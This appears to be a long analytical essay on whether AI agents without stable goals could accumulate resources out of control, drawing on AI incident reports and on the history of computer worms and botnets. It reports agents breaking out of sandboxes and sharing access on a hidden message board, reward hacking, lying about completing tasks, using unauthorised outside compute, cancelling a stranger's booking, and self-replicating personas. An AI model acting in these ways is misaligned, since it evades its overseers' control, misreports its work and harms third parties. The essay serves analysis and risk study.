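*Personality Self-Replicators* describes how people's personal agents could start such a lineage. An OpenClaw agent usually sends its prompts to a company's model over the internet, so a new copy needs the small text files, a server, and eventually some way to pay, but not the model's weights. In the post's harmless example, an owner asks an agent to copy itself to a rented server, and by morning there are two agents with the same personality. Copying is more worrying when the owner has stopped paying attention or no longer controls the server.

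The agents could then become better at spreading, both because each one tries to get around the obstacles it meets and because selection favors the versions that spread most. It makes no difference whether an agent's personality is in any sense genuine, just as a chain letter can spread whether or not it is true.

The agents depend on other people's models, which is a serious weakness. The post's author thought that only a few companies had models good enough for long tasks, so those companies could do a lot to stop the first wave. But agents could switch between providers and might later use open-source models. The author expected that shutting them down would range from simple to very difficult, and that the harm would be more like that of computer viruses than a threat to humanity.

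In the discussion under the post, one commenter gave even odds of seeing such replicators by the end of 2026. The author put the chance that they would cause serious harm in 2026 below 20 percent, not counting scams that people start. The two estimates are compatible, since replicators could appear and do little damage. The author said this estimate of harm had changed rapidly over the previous month and would probably change again. Another commenter had once thought that such agents could spiral out of control within weeks or months, but now considered this wrong because the agents had not been autonomous enough. In notes added to the post in March 2026, the author credited first an earlier essay and then RepliBench with identifying the threat earlier.

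A commenter who used an OpenClaw agent for research found it too passive to start such a process because it kept asking for permission. They expected the risk to become much more serious in six to nine months, when open-source models would match the best models of the time. Anthropic's October finding that a downloadable model could replicate fits the forecast about models' abilities, but it does not show that a lineage of personal agents has begun to spread.

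The commenter who gave even odds expected early replicators to be numerous and bad at nearly everything, to need few resources each, and to waste most of what they took. If so, the incoherence argument is somewhat weaker, because a population can grow while most of its members fail, as long as each copy leaves more than one successor on average. But the author pointed out that many lineages die out, and that the outcome depends heavily on how well a typical mutated copy does compared with its parent.

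### Personas that spread through their users

People can also do the copying. To learn what chatbots were doing with users who had developed psychosis, Adele Lopez searched hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites for *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Lopez reported that certain chatbot personas persuaded their users to promote particular interests, including "awakening" more such personas. Lopez called them spiral personas because many kept returning to the theme of spirals. Most cases looked parasitic to Lopez, who nevertheless thought that many were fairly harmless and that psychosis was the exception.

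*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up by another writer, describes the personas as spreading through "seeds" and "spores" as well as by influencing their users' behavior. If this is right, it is an exception to Boudry's point that deployed models gain nothing by influencing people. A persona that gets its user to post its text online can produce more copies of itself than one that doesn't, even though the underlying model stays the same.

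Lopez's search supports the claim that many users posted similar material on behalf of their chatbots, but it is much weaker evidence of inheritance. Users of the same model might get similar personas because the model tends to produce them, without any text having passed between users. Distinguishing these explanations would require tracing particular texts from user to user and comparing the results with conversations that had no such contact. A search for striking cases also cannot establish how common the personas are or how fast they spread. The users are not necessarily victims, either. One reader of *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggested that they may believe they are helping fellow sentient beings, which would make this misguided altruism rather than parasitism.

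*Persona self-replication experiment* (2026) provides better evidence that a persona can survive copying. The experimenters took an "awakened" persona from online communities and trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to support it. The persona then directed its own replication onto the ordinary GPT-4o and onto Llama 3.3, a model from a different company. The persona had trouble telling the copy from itself. The experimenters arranged the whole process, so the result concerns how accurately a persona can be copied, not whether personas spread unaided. In Lopez's cases, the personas mainly gain their users' time and attention. This would become runaway acquisition only if that attention brought in compute, money or access that produced more copies.

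### Processes that no member intends

A process can also outlast its members without copying any of them. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch tells several stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction although no single person or machine is the cause. A robust agent-agnostic process continues in much the same way whichever agents carry out its parts. Critch's more obvious examples are wars and economies.

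One of the stories concerns a "production web" of automated companies that supply one another with materials, machines and electricity. As the web grows, it depends less on outside companies, until it can run without them. Competitive pressure to produce keeps it going. A company that holds back loses business to one that doesn't, so the work still gets done even if the company fails. This resembles natural selection among companies but requires less inheritance, because a replacement only has to do the same job.

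Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, says the term "agent-agnostic" applies where roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the outcome better than particular agents do. The earlier example of agents that sell services to one another fits this description. Someone who examined each agent separately would find an ordinary task goal and no reason for the total to keep growing.

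One objection is that a company whose machines faithfully served its shareholders would not use its resources against their interests, even inside such a web. But what is good for each company's shareholders can be bad for everyone else, or for the same shareholders once every company does it. In the market example, better-behaved agents would still crowd out other customers as long as they kept filling orders. Gilbert recommends examining features of the market as a whole, such as monopolies and regulation.

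Critch's argument is more plausible for legal growth than for growth by theft, because every company in the web has customers and suppliers who benefit from keeping it running. The argument also relies on people more than the word "agent-agnostic" suggests. Until the web can run entirely by itself, owners must keep paying for the machines, which they do because the machines make them money.

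## The views that put the cause in assigned tasks or in the people behind them

Owners who keep paying for machines also decide what the machines work on. Two views start from those assignments, and both hold that agents can do harm without a lasting goal of their own. The first holds that the pressure to complete ordinary tasks can lead agents to acquire far more than anyone asked for. The second holds that agents do what people told, trained or allowed them to do, so the danger comes from careless companies and criminals.

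### From a hard task to shared access

The task-pressure argument begins with training, in which developers have a model attempt many tasks and reinforce whatever behavior scores well. If the scorer checks only the result, an agent that cheats undetected gets the same reinforcement as one that solves the problem. Researchers call such cheating reward hacking. OpenAI found that it increased during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Agents searched for hidden files more and more often and probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this behavior.

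In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, Professor Justin Cappos says that models pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless developers explicitly train them not to. Instructions are less reliable than training. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review from a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat even while citing them in their reasoning.

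Difficulty matters because an agent that can finish a job properly gains little by cheating. The July incident began during a test called ExploitGym, in which agents must exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22 percent), but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their unsanctioned message board were among those 198. The agents most involved were therefore those that could not finish. Agents with easier tasks may have finished before they found the board, so the comparison does not show whether the others had more motive to cheat or only more time.

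A password or an internet connection helps with almost any task, while the answer to one task rarely helps with another. Greenblatt examined 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during its busiest hour. Nearly all aimed to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and 66 also showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. That figure is approximate, because other AI agents classified the 100 and the investigators did not check the results closely.

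Finally, agents need a way to pass on what they find. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* describes how one such channel began. A model could not finish a task because its sandbox blocked access to Google Drive. It tried and failed to get past the server that enforced the block, but found it could post messages on it. Other models found the messages and replied. When one of them later reached the internet, it told the rest how. The first model had been trying to finish its own task, and the later ones started with access they had not had to find themselves.

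### METR's account of motive

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applies this reasoning to agents that work inside AI companies. With the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR assessed whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It considered means, motive and opportunity separately, and concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

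An AI agent might start a rogue deployment simply to get more compute for its assigned task, without having plans of its own. In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), the podcast host Rob Wiblin calls this the main reason that a model in mid-2026 might do so. Agents usually have limited compute and must finish before their credits run out, so extra compute makes success more likely. Wiblin explains the motive as a side effect of training models to be very aggressive about solving problems or, more precisely, about convincing people that they have solved them.

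In one small-scale example of this reasoning, testers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a password and told it to use an older model, GPT-3.5, for part of a problem, but the account had run out of credit. The agent acknowledged that the instructions called for GPT-3.5, but noted that the scorer would test only the output. It then searched online for someone offering a free AI model and used that instead. No one had asked it to find outside compute, and it had no use for any after the problem was done. Because the agent kept nothing, the case is weak evidence of accumulation, though it is good evidence that running out of credit does not necessarily stop an agent.

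How often agents behave this way depends on the task. On one programming task, once METR had made it hard enough, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts. The companies report much lower rates, which Wiblin attributes to easier tasks. Newer models do not always behave better. GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29 percent of samples, compared with 7 percent for its predecessor. Developers can train against the cheating they notice, but training reinforces the cheating they miss, and they will miss more of it on tasks that are harder to check.

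### Whether the pressure ends with the task

One objection is that task pressure lasts only as long as the task. METR's own findings give this some support. In its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, METR says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to finish. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

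The July incident also supports the objection in one respect. On July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at once, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Activity fell sharply after that, while Hugging Face had yet to lock out the remaining agents. The agents had broken into another company's servers, but they still depended on runs that OpenAI had started and was paying for.

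However, an agent may keep working on a task after its work is good enough. The ExploitGym agents soon had a way to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, but they kept going for days because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Their tasks also didn't include a condition for giving up. The agents resembled Bostrom's imagined paperclip maker, which keeps acquiring resources to check work it has already finished.

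Tasks also overlap. The agent that set up the main message board gave its notes to a newly launched agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The investigator Ajeya Cotra had expected none of this. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes projects that lasted several agent "lifetimes", and agents that risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the others. Cotra calls this peer altruism. It had limits, since one agent prepared an experiment that would have sent the others information about the scorer, then dismantled it minutes before submitting its work because the risk to its own score was too high. But enough agents passed on their work for the projects to continue without them. Such handovers can satisfy the persistence premise even though no single agent does.

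Owners also supply new tasks, so the pressure on a whole population can continue indefinitely, but constant pressure is not enough for runaway growth. Suppose owners assign 1,000 tasks a week, one task in 50 leaves behind a working password, and passwords last ten weeks on average. The agents gain 20 passwords a week, and their stock levels off at about 200. Doubling the tasks would raise it to about 400. This is a serious security problem, but it fails the feedback test. For the stock to compound, each password would have to lead to more than one new password before it expired.

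The July agents briefly met that condition when a few exposed credentials got them into servers that held many more. Task pressure is therefore enough to start acquisition, and shared channels can keep it going after any one job ends. Whether the acquisition then compounds depends on what the agents find.

### Doing what they were trained to do

Some critics think the task-pressure account focuses too much on the agents and not enough on the people who run them. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, an Associated Press story, quotes Vishal Misra, a professor and vice dean of computing and AI at Columbia University. Misra said that the agents in the July incident "did exactly what they were trained to do" under extremely lax security, and that no security engineer would have let such a system run. Misra thinks the agents communicated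 because doing so had earned them rewards. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, called the hack an example of negligence.

OpenAI's account supports much of this. The company had relaxed its usual safeguards for the test. One of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the first security incident in July did not know what this meant. OpenAI also believes the unauthorized communication began when agents generalized from training in which it lets them delegate work to one another.

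Misra's statement about rewards goes somewhat further than the evidence supports. OpenAI trains agents to communicate through a dedicated tool when they share a task. The July agents had different tasks and no such tool, and OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. They had learned to communicate on shared tasks, and then did so where nobody wanted them to.

Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, objects to the word "rogue", arguing that it treats software as a being with desires and so lets companies avoid responsibility. Higgins was writing about later incidents in which OpenAI agents got into outside databases, including Australian and US government ones. Higgins described such actions as unexpected but not restricted. That description may fit those incidents, but it does not fit the attack on Hugging Face. The agents there were instructed to use only the specified flaw, and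 Greenblatt quotes one agent reasoning that the user had authorized only the target server.

Trent (2026), in *Rogue AI isn’t rebellion. It’s obedience*, offers a more careful version, in which an AI system does "exactly what it was told to do, or what it was allowed to do". Trent compares such a system to a navigation program that has to reach the airport as fast as possible and plots a route through a park. Trent concedes that the path an agent finds often violates the spirit of what the user wanted. This brings the "obedience" reading close to the task-pressure view, since under both, agents will do things that their users would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

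### Explaining an outcome nobody requested

An agent may do something because it was told to, trained to or allowed to, and a case from Australia shows how much these explanations can differ. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that a man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waitlist for a fitness class. The assistant discovered that the booking system did not prevent one customer from canceling another's place, and removed a stranger from the list. The man had not told it to cancel anyone's booking, and the gym's software allowed the cancellation only in the sense that it did not block it.

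The request explains why the assistant was working on the waitlist, but not why it removed a stranger. Another assistant with the same request could have reported that the class was full. Explaining the removal also requires knowing how the assistant had learned to treat obstacles.

Misra's appeal to training does supply the missing part, but the task-pressure argument also starts from training. If training rewards agents for getting past obstacles, agents that "did what they were trained to do" may well do things that neither their trainers nor their users want. The companies can still be fully to blame for outcomes they never requested, much as the owner of a badly built dam is to blame for a flood.

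The practical disagreement is over what to fix. If lax security was the main cause, better sandboxes should prevent another such attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that Cotra thinks securing test environments alone is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motivation will be much more capable in six months and will search for any remaining weaknesses. A reader of Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI had not run its tests on machines with no internet connection. Complete isolation would have prevented this attack, but it is impossible for agents whose work requires the internet, and these are the agents that could accumulate resources in ordinary use. Security can only limit what they reach, so what they try to do matters more.

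### Criminals as the nearer danger

Other people behind the agents mean to do harm. In an experiment by Palisade Research, AI models copied themselves between deliberately vulnerable machines after researchers told them to. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that the more realistic near-term threat was "threat actors using agentic AI to accelerate familiar attack chains". He considered self-replication probably less urgent than ransomware and credential theft, but a warning of where those threats were going.

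Similarly, the OpenAI researcher Michael Dalton said after the July incident that attackers would soon deploy groups of agents like these on purpose. In *Rogue AI*, Furze (2026) mentions that a government in the Asia-Pacific had already lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents, but does not count this loss as a case of rogue AI.

The best argument for putting misuse first is that accumulation still needs a lasting goal, and criminals supply the one that agents with short tasks lack. A criminal wants money month after month, can restart agents after a takedown, and can choose targets that pay. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from technology, makes a related point in Ortutay's story. An AI system might have no clear motive to break into a hospital, but a person who wants a ransom does.

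This argument is persuasive about which harm is likely to be more common, but it is less helpful on runaway acquisition, because growth that a criminal wants fails the intention test. Misuse and task pressure can also occur together. A criminal who tells agents to collect as many passwords as possible has given them a task with no natural end, and has little reason to set limits. If the agents then take more than the criminal can use or keep track of, misuse has led to unintended growth.

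### A hundred agents and one account

The difference between the views is easier to see in a case with no criminal and no hacking. Suppose a firm tells its hundred report-writing agents to finish quickly. They share a cloud account with enough spare credit to run 200 extra servers, and nobody has told them whether they may use that credit. One agent starts a second server, finishes sooner and leaves a note explaining how. Within a week the agents are running all 200 extra servers.

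Both views predict this much, because the agents were under pressure to be quick and the firm carelessly left the credit where they could use it. The bill is therefore not evidence for one view over the other.

Now suppose the firm caps the account and tells the agents to use only their own servers. If careless management was the only cause, the extra servers should disappear for good. Any later growth should come from a permission the firm forgot to remove, or from a person who gave a different order, such as an employee who has the agents mine cryptocurrency on the side. The task-pressure view predicts that some agents will look for servers elsewhere, perhaps through a free trial or another department's account, and that these will mostly be agents that cannot finish their reports in time.

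The firm could test this by giving half the agents reports they can finish and the other half reports that require figures that do not exist. Both halves would have the same permissions and the same instruction. If neither half goes beyond its own servers, the cap and the instruction were enough. If the half with impossible reports goes beyond them much more often, difficulty is driving the acquisition, since nothing else differs. The firm could also let agents hand in "this report cannot be finished" without penalty. On the task-pressure view, this should reduce the search for extra servers even with security unchanged. Misra could accept that result, having traced the behavior to training, but it would count against the view that agents take only what their operators tell or permit them to take.

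To find evidence of runaway growth, the firm would have to run a longer test, keeping the number and difficulty of the reports constant and watching the total number of servers. If the agents settle at, say, 60 servers on other departments' accounts, they are taking only what the work requires. If the total keeps rising because each account leads them to others, the growth has become self-sustaining. It might go unnoticed for some time, and Aguirre points out that an agent running on outside machines may be hard to switch off because the people paying for those machines don't know it is there.

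The firm could also cause the growth without noticing. If reports arrive faster and the managers respond by ordering more, the agents will need more servers, but the managers will see only that the system is working well.

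## What computer worms and botnets show

Computer worms have no goals, yet over four decades they have repeatedly spread beyond anyone's control and taken over hundreds of thousands of machines. This is strong evidence that growth doesn't require a goal. But people have usually had to step in to make money or get useful work from those machines.

### The arithmetic of an outbreak

The standard model of an epidemic also describes worms. Let s be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has not reached and nobody has repaired. Let b be the infection rate, meaning the number of machines that one infected machine would infect per hour if all of them were still open. Let r be the removal rate, the share of infected machines that drop out each hour because someone cleans them or switches them off. The number of infections then changes each hour by

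(b × s − r) × infected machines

An infection lasts 1/r hours on average and causes b × s new ones an hour, so it causes b × s / r new infections over its lifetime. The number of infections grows while this figure, called the reproduction number, is above one, which means b × s is larger than r.

Suppose an infected machine infects another every two hours at the start (b = 0.5), and a tenth of infected machines drop out each hour (r = 0.1). The reproduction number starts at 5 and falls to 1 when only a fifth of the vulnerable machines are still open to infection. The worm then dies out if cleaned machines stay protected, but if they can be reinfected, the infection settles at a level where each infected machine infects one other on average before dropping out.

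In the earlier arithmetic of weekly gains and losses, b × s corresponds to g and r to l, but g now falls as open machines run out. Defenders can lower b by filtering traffic, lower s by repairing machines before the worm arrives, or raise r by cleaning up faster. None of these quantities depends on the program's goals.

### Four worms that spread too well

*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes the first worm to get out of hand, which was meant to be useful. Xerox's research center in Palo Alto had more than 100 computers on one network, and many stood idle at night. Shoch and Hupp wrote worms, programs that ran on several of these machines at once. Each worm had a set number of parts, and if one stopped responding, the others found an idle machine and copied the program onto it.

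One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines. In the morning they found dozens of machines crashed, and those that people restarted soon crashed again. They suspected that one copy of the worm had become corrupted. It crashed every machine it reached, so the worm stayed below its set number of parts and kept searching for more machines. Some computers were behind locked doors, where nobody could switch them off. Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency signal that told every part to stop. It worked, but about 100 machines around the building were left dead.

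The worm grew even though its target was only a handful of machines. Still, the growth fails the feedback test, because a crashed machine could not recruit others. Shoch and Hupp also identified a way for worms to multiply without corruption. If a network fault cut a worm in two, each part replaced the other, leaving two worms when the connection returned. They later wrote a separate program that monitored the network and could shut down any worm that grew too large. After that, some worms ran for weeks without trouble.

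Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a worm onto the early internet in November 1988. He designed it to check whether a computer already had a copy, since several copies would slow the machine and attract attention. But administrators could have kept the worm out by faking a "yes", so he made it copy itself anyway one time in seven. Morris underestimated how often the copies would check the same machine. A computer that answered "yes" 70 times would pick up about ten extra copies, each using processing time and trying to spread further.

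According to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the Morris worm infected up to 6,000 of the just over 60,000 computers on the network within hours. University experts removed it from most sites within two days, and it did no permanent damage. Morris wanted the worm to spread, but not to multiply on machines it already held. It did multiply there, and the extra copies left less usable computing power on each machine. The number of copies can therefore rise while the resources available to them shrink.

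Code Red, in July 2001, is the clearest example of how much a worm's growth depends on feedback. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) explains that a bug in the first version made every copy try the same sequences of addresses. New copies mostly repeated the work of old ones, so the worm spread at a steady pace and never infected many machines. A second version, nearly identical but without the bug, appeared on July 19. Early that day, each infected server infected about 1.8 others an hour.

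At that rate, infections double every ln 2 / 1.8 = 0.39 hours, or about 23 minutes. Growing from one infection to the 359,000 that Code Red reached that day takes about 18 doublings, or roughly seven hours at the initial pace. But the pace slowed as fewer vulnerable servers remained uninfected. Once half were infected, each copy found only 0.9 new ones an hour, and at 90 percent it found 0.18. CAIDA, a group that measures internet traffic, recorded exponential growth from 11:00 to 16:30 UTC. The curve that Staniford and colleagues fitted to the traffic reaches the halfway point at about 17:00.

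Their version of the model leaves out r because it assumes infected servers stay infected. That is a reasonable approximation for a single day, though CAIDA found that repairs during the day accounted for part of the gap between the model and the measurements.

Code Red had almost run out of vulnerable servers to infect when its code made it stop spreading at midnight UTC. But some infected servers had wrong clocks and carried on, and on August 1 the code allowed every copy to spread again. This time each infected server infected about 0.7 others an hour, so infections doubled about once an hour. Because the code had not changed, Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had repaired slightly more than half the vulnerable servers by then. The repairs slowed the second outbreak but did not prevent it. To stop it through removal alone, defenders would have had to clean or disconnect each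 infected server within about an hour and a half of infection, on average.

Infections by the Slammer worm, also known as Sapphire, doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). The worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000. It carried no destructive instructions, but the traffic it generated disrupted cash machines and airline flights.

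Slammer also slowed its own growth. After about three minutes, its copies were sending so much traffic that they congested the network. Within an hour, many sites had begun filtering that traffic. This relieved the congestion but didn't limit the number of infections, because the worm had already reached almost every machine it could infect. Moore and colleagues concluded that defenses against worms this fast have to be automatic.

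Their doubling times, including about 37 minutes for Code Red, are not directly comparable with the 23 minutes above. They appear to divide one by the infection rate, which ignores the fact that new copies start to spread at once. If new copies are included, Slammer's estimated seven infections a minute would give a doubling time of about six seconds. By either method, Slammer spread more than 200 times as fast as Code Red.

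### Botnets that nobody runs

The Code Red and Slammer worms grew through feedback, because each computer they infected helped infect others. But whoever released them presumably wanted them to spread, so it is unclear how much of their growth was unintended. Abandoned botnets are a better test because nobody still wants them to spread.

Conficker began to spread in November 2008. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) puts its size at over 10 million Windows computers. Each day, infected machines checked a new set of 250 web addresses for instructions, and a coalition of companies and researchers blocked or registered those addresses before the worm's author could use them. The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review based on interviews with 15 members of the coalition,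 reports that they saw keeping the worm's author from controlling the botnet as their main success and not cleaning the infected computers as their main failure.

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found nearly a million computers still infected with Conficker six years after the coalition had cut them off, and long after the attackers had abandoned them. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37 percent a year, so it took about 18 months to halve. National centers set up to help people clean their computers had no visible effect. People seemed to remove the infections even more slowly than they replaced computers running Windows XP. Bekker reports that as many as 500,000 computers could still have been under Conficker's control in 2019.

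PlugX started as a spying tool. According to the US Justice Department, the Chinese government paid a hacking group, Mustang Panda, to develop one version of it. In 2020 the group gave this version the ability to spread by itself from computer to computer on USB drives. By September 2023 nobody was using the server that this version contacted for commands. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) describes how the French security company Sekoia took over the server's internet address for $7.

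They had expected a few thousand infected computers, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*, but between 90,000 and 100,000 internet addresses contacted the server every day. Over six months the total passed 2.5 million addresses. Internet providers often give a computer a new address, as Asghari and colleagues explain, so one infected machine can appear many times in a long log. The daily figure is therefore a better guide to the number of infected computers. It shows that the worm had survived, but not how many infections were new.

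Sekoia could have ordered the infected computers to delete the worm, but this would have meant changing other people's machines in many countries without permission, so it left the decision to national authorities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for the server's records, 22 expressed interest in removing the worm, and ten went ahead. The campaign sent removal instructions to 5,539 addresses. In the United States, the FBI deleted the worm from about 4,258 computers and networks by January 2025. Both figures are small compared with the daily count. Cleaning a computer also does not clean infected USB drives that are not plugged in, and Aimé and Meslay call the worm "nearly unstoppable" because of how it spreads.

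The best evidence that spread can continue without anyone in charge comes from Mozi, a botnet of home routers, video recorders and similar devices that appeared in 2019. In late 2023 someone, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update that shut it down on infected devices. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, measured what remained in 2025 and found about 12,500 infected devices a day, close to the numbers in studies from before the shutdown. The figure stayed fairly stable for months, and they found no new versions or new instructions from an operator.

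The botnet's size stayed stable while the infected devices kept changing. Half of all infections lasted about ten hours or less, and the average was 49 hours. To stay the same size, the botnet had to replace itself roughly every two days, which means a reproduction number of about 1. If the measured lifetimes are right, b × s was about 0.02 infections per hour, almost 90 times lower than Code Red's initial rate. Mozi still lasted, because restarting a device did not fix the fault that let the worm in, and people kept connecting old devices. Infections at one Pakistani internet provider rose from 4 sources to 1,014 during the study period, and Mohammed and colleagues suspect that outdated equipment had come online there.

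The abandoned botnets pass two of the tests for runaway acquisition, since nobody wants them and they are hard to stop, but they don't show continuing growth. Conficker was shrinking, Mozi held steady, and the PlugX figures don't show whether it was growing or shrinking. The worms grew fast earlier, when their makers wanted them to spread and there were plenty of machines to infect. The abandoned botnets do show that many machines can stay infected for years after the people in charge are gone.

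### Spreading without profiting

An infected machine is a resource only to someone who can use it. The Slammer worm infected 75,000 machines and used them only to find more machines to infect. Devices in the Mozi botnet were still trying to connect to a reporting address that appeared to be offline.

Conficker shows the difference most clearly because it once made money. On April 9, 2009, its operators used machines they could still reach to install a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100. Asghari and colleagues report that close to a million people bought it. Police in several countries later arrested people connected with the ring behind the sales, which they valued at $72 million. Bekker calls the campaign "low-yield". Both accounts may be right, because Asghari and colleagues think the operators were probably paid for each installation, in which case most of the sales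 money would have gone to others. When the operators left, the income stopped, but hundreds of thousands of machines stayed infected.

Other botnets have earned money in different ways. Mohammed and colleagues list sending spam, faking clicks on advertisements, hiding the source of other crimes, and mining cryptocurrency (using computing power to earn digital coins). Mirai, which controlled 200,000 to 300,000 household devices at its peak, flooded targets with up to 1.1 terabits of traffic a second. This made it a powerful weapon, but people still had to choose its targets or find customers for it.

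Shoch and Hupp ran into the same limit with worms built for legitimate work. Their simplest worm only kept itself running and needed no central control. To make an animated film, they added a control machine that sent each part of the worm a frame to draw and collected the results. Another control machine directed network tests on as many as 120 computers. Their alarm-clock worm could telephone people at set times without a central machine, but only because programmers had written that job into it and users had asked for calls.

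This last example shows that the operator does not have to be present all the time, because someone can write a profitable job into a program in advance. A mining botnet might keep producing coins after its operators disappeared, since the software would go on paying into the account they had chosen. But nobody would be left to spend the coins on more machines. The botnet would still have a way to spread, but the money would not help it do so.

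Access that accumulates without a purpose can still become dangerous if someone later finds a use for it. Sekoia paid $7 for an IP address that let it send commands to tens of thousands of infected computers, and a criminal could have bought the same address. Aimé and Meslay warn that an apparently dead botnet can always be put to new use.

### What this means for agents without stable goals

Computer worms are close to decisive evidence that programs with no goal can accumulate access to machines. Code Red and Slammer had no lasting goal, yet each machine they infected helped infect others until few vulnerable ones were left. The argument that accumulation needs a lasting goal is therefore wrong about access, though worms give it some support when the resource is money or useful computing.

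A defender of that argument could reply that worms do serve a goal, which their author built into the code. This is a fair point about where worms come from, since most software does not copy itself and nothing in the history of worms suggests that it will start to. But a worm can spread without its author's continued involvement or beyond what its author intended. Mozi kept spreading after its authors had gone, and the Xerox worm spread although its authors wanted only a few machines. Once a program can copy itself, its further growth depends more on whether there are open machines than on whether anyone still wants it to spread.

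For agents, the question is therefore whether anything in their surroundings copies them, rather than what goals they have. Some scaffolds already start subagents, and a scaffold might also replace agents that stop responding, as the parts of the Xerox worm replaced one another. If it replaced agents by mistake while they were still running, it could end up running many more than its owner intended. This fault would be easier to stop than Code Red if all the agents ran on one owner's account.

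*Task goals* are harder to compare with worms because they end. The nearest equivalent is Code Red's instruction to stop at midnight. Almost every copy stopped, but a few on servers with wrong clocks kept the worm going. Suppose one copy in 10,000 had missed the cutoff, leaving about 36 of the original 359,000. At the rate measured in August, those 36 could grow to 140,000 in about half a day. A stopping condition in each agent is therefore a weak safeguard if the agents that miss it can multiply. If they can't, they remain a small and probably expensive nuisance. The same is true of a server that a finished agent leaves running, unless the server starts new agents.

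Worms with conflicting purposes have limited one another, but the owners did not regain control of their machines. Code Red II, an unrelated worm released in August 2001, held back Code Red for a while. In September, a third worm, Nimda, spread partly through machines that Code Red II had left exposed. Staniford and colleagues tracked the machines attacking one laboratory and found about 20,000 that had carried two of these worms and 1,000 that had carried all three. Competition between AI agents might similarly change which agent holds a resource while the total they hold stays high, and what one agent leaves behind might help its rivals.

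Worms provide the least evidence about *drifting goals*. The closest case is the corrupted Xerox copy, where the change made the program useless as well as uncontrolled. Most random changes to a small program probably break it, whereas a language model can still act on instructions that have lost a detail or gained a sentence. Mozi showed no drift of this kind. Five versions were in circulation and no new one appeared, although one became more common from August 2025 for reasons the researchers could not establish. Mozi is therefore also limited as evidence about natural selection, which could act only on the five existing versions.

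### Where the comparison breaks down

Agents that have to carry their own model would be harder to spread than worms because models are much larger. Slammer was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single message. Code Red took about 4 kilobytes and Nimda about 60. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte, more than 2.5 billion times as much as Slammer. Sending it over a connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 22 hours, so each copy could make at most about one more a day. Few machines could run the model, so s would also be small.

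An outbreak of large models would therefore spread much more slowly than the Slammer worm, giving defenders days rather than minutes to respond. But a slow outbreak can still last. Each device in the Mozi botnet needed to cause only one new infection every two days, and it was hard to remove infections faster than that from devices belonging to thousands of careless owners.

OpenClaw agents mostly avoid this limit, because the text files they would need to copy are slightly smaller than Nimda and could travel as easily. But they still rely on a model supplied by a company that might notice them, and none of the worms here depended so heavily on such a supplier.

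The ability to adapt, by contrast, favors growth. Each worm could use only the openings its author had prepared for, so its supply of machines shrank as owners made repairs. Conficker overcame this for a time, which the Rendon Group credits to its author, who released five versions in response to the defenders. An agent that could find new openings itself would do part of the author's work. In the model, it would raise s as defenders tried to lower it, and it might lower r by avoiding removal. Worms driven by language models test this more directly than any of the older cases.

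An agent might also do the work of a botnet's operator. It could find a paid job, collect the money and rent another machine, using its earnings to grow. No worm described here could do this. Earning money would matter more to an agent than to a worm, because a worm runs on its victims' computers and uses so little power that they may not notice. Conficker could remain on an old office computer for years, whereas a large model needs expensive processors that somebody pays for by the hour.

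## What runaway trading, pricing and billing programs show

Worms rarely handled money, but trading and pricing programs deal almost entirely with it, and some have run far out of control although nobody gave them a goal of accumulating anything. In the best-recorded cases, the amounts involved became enormous while the owners gained nothing or lost heavily. Growth evidently starts easily by accident, but these cases don't show that it can fund further growth.

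### When automated rules feed each other

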